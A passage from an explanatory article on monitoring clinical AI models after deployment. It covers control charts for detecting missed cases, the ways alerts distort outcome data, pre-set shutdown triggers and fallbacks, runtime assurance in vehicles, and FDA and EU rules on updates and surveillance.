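where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 91 ill patients, the hospital would expect the model to catch about 77, and it would raise the alarm at 71 or fewer.

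If 2% of patients have the disease, 91 ill patients means 4,550 patients in total. At 50 patients a day, that takes three months, plus the time needed to confirm the last diagnoses. By then the model will have missed about nine more patients than it would have without the fault.

Smaller drops take much longer to detect. Detecting a drop from 85% to 80% requires 342 ill patients, which takes almost a year. If the ten-point drop affects only a group that makes up a tenth of patients, detecting it in that group takes two and a half years. Five hospitals of the same size could detect the ten-point drop in 18 days by pooling their results, if the same fault affects them all, as a bad software update might.

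The calculation also assumes that the hospital eventually finds out about every ill patient. Some diseases soon become apparent, but for others staff would have to re-examine patients whom the model had cleared. With a specificity of 90% and the original sensitivity, only about one cleared patient in 300 is ill, so finding each missed case would take a lot of work.

Clinicians have to decide what drop in performance is unacceptable. Dolin and colleagues distinguish between testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount and testing whether it is below a fixed minimum. A hospital could tolerate a small drop if the model started well above the minimum, but should act on the same drop if the model barely met it.

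### A control chart for missed cases

A hospital that repeats a 5% test every month on new patients has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids separate monthly tests by keeping a running total. For the fall from 85% to 75%, the total changes after each confirmed case:

- if the model missed the patient, add ln(0.25/0.15), or 0.51
- if the model caught the patient, subtract ln(0.85/0.75), or 0.13
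- if the total is below zero, reset it to zero

When the model catches 85% of ill patients, these steps lower the total by an average of 0.03 per patient, so it stays near zero. If the model catches only 75%, the steps raise the total by an average of about 0.03 per patient, and it eventually crosses a limit that triggers an alarm. With a limit of 3, six misses in a row would be enough. A lower limit detects a fall sooner but causes more false alarms, so the hospital should try several limits on simulated data before choosing one.

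This simple version assumes the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a chart that estimates the original performance from the data and adjusts its limit over time to control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. They used it to track the calibration of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a continually retrained version remained well calibrated.

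However, Dolin and colleagues point out that continual retraining needs a steady supply of confirmed outcomes, can follow random fluctuations in the data, and leaves auditors with a model that keeps changing. Occasional updates, each tested beforehand, are easier for most hospitals to control.

### When the alert changes the outcome

Treatment prompted by an alert can make an accurate model seem to overestimate risk. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. If doctors treat 80 of them and treatment halves the risk for those 80, then 16 treated and 8 untreated patients deteriorate, so the recorded rate is 24%.

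The effect could be substantial. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. This doesn't prove that the alerts prevented deaths, but if they did, a model that predicts death from sepsis would seem to overstate the risk.

Feng and colleagues consider monitoring only the patients who did not get the extra treatment. In the example, eight of those 20 patients deteriorated, which is the correct 40%. This works if doctors' choices depend only on the model's score, or on other information that the chart accounts for. If doctors notice something unrecorded and treat the sicker patients, the remaining 20 might have a true risk of only 30%. The chart can still detect a change in the model if that ten-point gap stays constant.

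Growing trust in the model can break this condition. If doctors begin to treat 95 of the 100 patients, the five they leave out may be healthier than the earlier 20, and are too few to reveal a problem quickly. Feng and colleagues warn that over-trust can delay detection for this reason. They also advise against monitoring AUROC or overall accuracy in untreated patients without a correction, because most of those patients have low scores and the mix of patients changes as doctors' treatment habits change.

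Randomly withholding a small share of alerts would give cleaner data. This may be acceptable while nobody knows whether the alerts help patients, but it is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they do.

### Deciding in advance when to switch off

Staff who depend on a system will be reluctant to stop using it, particularly on a busy day, so the hospital should decide before launch which limits will trigger a fallback. The limits below are invented examples for a sepsis model that normally raises alerts for 9% of patients.

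| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or zero values | Twice the usual share for an hour | Hide the affected scores and repair the data supply |
| Input distribution | A clear shift two weeks running | Review 50 recent cases and look for the cause |
| Patients with alerts | Above 12% or below 6% for two days | Decide the same day whether to pause |
| Overrides | 15 points above normal for a week | Read the reasons staff gave |
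| Confirmed outcomes | The control chart crosses its limit | Pause, unless the model still does better than the fallback |

One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to switch the model off without waiting for the vendor or a committee. Wong and colleagues say that any health system that uses alerts is responsible for rapidly assessing and disabling them. In *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* (Becker's Hospital Review), a hospital leader says most organisations may not have a defined owner for ongoing monitoring.

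Whoever decides whether to switch the model off should compare its current performance with that of the fallback, the procedure that would replace it, rather than with its own past performance. If the model's sensitivity has dropped to 75% but nurses using a paper checklist catch 60% of septic patients, switching it off would probably cause more missed cases. If the checklist catches 80%, the hospital should switch the model off. The hospital can only make this comparison if it has recently measured how well the fallback performs.

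The hospital also needs enough staff for the fallback. If a model clears 600 X-rays a day by itself and a radiologist needs two minutes for each, switching it off adds 20 hours of reading a day. Skills can also fade, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests, so staff should regularly work some shifts without the model and record their results. Sometimes the hospital can limit the disruption by switching the model off for only one scanner or one group of patients.

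Rolling back to an earlier version is a good response to a faulty update, but it is less useful when the patients or treatments have changed, because the old version will usually have the same problem. To roll back, the hospital needs to have kept the old model file, the old threshold, the code that prepares the inputs and, for a language model, the instructions staff used. The old version must also accept current data, which it may not do if the laboratory has changed its codes. Running it silently for a few weeks after each update would show whether it still works with current data. If a language model runs on the vendor's computers, the contract should specify how long the old version will remain available.

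Switching the system off or rolling it back doesn't help patients who have already received bad advice, so staff should use the stored versions and outputs to find those patients and review their cases.

### Backup controllers in aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers use a method called runtime assurance for control software that is too complex to verify. The complex controller normally steers the aircraft, while a simple monitor checks whether a verified backup could still keep it safe and switches to the backup before that stops being true. Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway whose edge is 10 metres from the centre line. If the backup needs up to 4 metres to stop a sideways drift, the monitor must switch by the time the aircraft is 6 metres off centre. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the network.

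Manufacturers design automated driving systems for particular roads, speeds and weather, known as the operational design domain. Near the limits of that domain, the car prompts the driver to take over or brings itself to a stop. Under the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond to the prompt, the car must begin a controlled stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt.

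Even stopping is not always safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Some medical devices have something close to a verified backup. An automated insulin pump that loses its glucose reading can return to a preset rate of insulin. A diagnostic model usually has no such backup. The aircraft's monitor can measure the distance to the edge of the taxiway, but a hospital has no instrument that measures how far a diagnosis is from the truth, and such an instrument would make the model unnecessary. Withholding the model's advice also does not stop the disease, so a patient with sepsis keeps getting worse while waiting for a doctor.

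When an AI system fails in a clinic, staff usually take over its work, and they can have to handle every patient at once. A breast-screening programme that has kept enough radiologists can go back to having two people read every image. A clinic that introduced software because it had no specialists may have no one to take over, so it should arrange help from another hospital before it starts using the software.

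### Rules on updates and monitoring

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the regulator to change an approved device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an optional alternative for devices that use AI, in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

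The plan has three parts. The first lists specific changes that the manufacturer can test and specifies whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, decide when to evaluate it, judge whether it passes, and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

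In slides on the guidance, the FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination with an imaging drug. The system's plan allows faster processing as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model, makes it 20% faster and shows that it performs as well as before, so the manufacturer does not need a new submission. It would need one to release a version for a different dose of the drug, because the plan does not mention that change.

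A hospital using such a device may therefore receive a retrained model that the regulator has not individually reviewed. The FDA recommends that labelling describe each change and summarise current performance. The hospital should ask for this information and repeat its local validation.

The EU places duties on both manufacturers and users. Under its Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must keep collecting evidence on how their devices perform after sale. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. Once its postponed rules apply, the AI Act will also require manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. Hospitals will have to monitor these systems according to the manufacturer's instructions and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system presents a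 risk, they will have to suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. A hospital that has never practised working without the system will find it hard to suspend its use.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered, AI-based healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment, so hospitals can't assume that vendors are monitoring their tools.

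In a 2024 survey published by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 79% of American hospitals that used predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them. Only 58% had done so for all or most of their models, and 18% did not know. About half the hospitals invited to take part responded. The question combined evaluation with monitoring, so a hospital that checked a model once could give the same answer as one that plots its missed cases every week.

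Nearly three quarters of the hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating models, and only 3% named none of the options offered. These answers are consistent with the concern about missing owners, because several groups can share responsibility for a model without any of their members having the authority to switch it off at night.

Hospitals are quickly adopting the kind of AI that is hardest to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Its most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations, but 34% of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Duke-Margolis (2026) calls for health systems to develop ways to identify and track safety events that involve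 AI. For discharge summaries, health systems could start by giving the next doctor a button to report false statements and by regularly checking a random sample against the full record, since a convincing error may never be reported.
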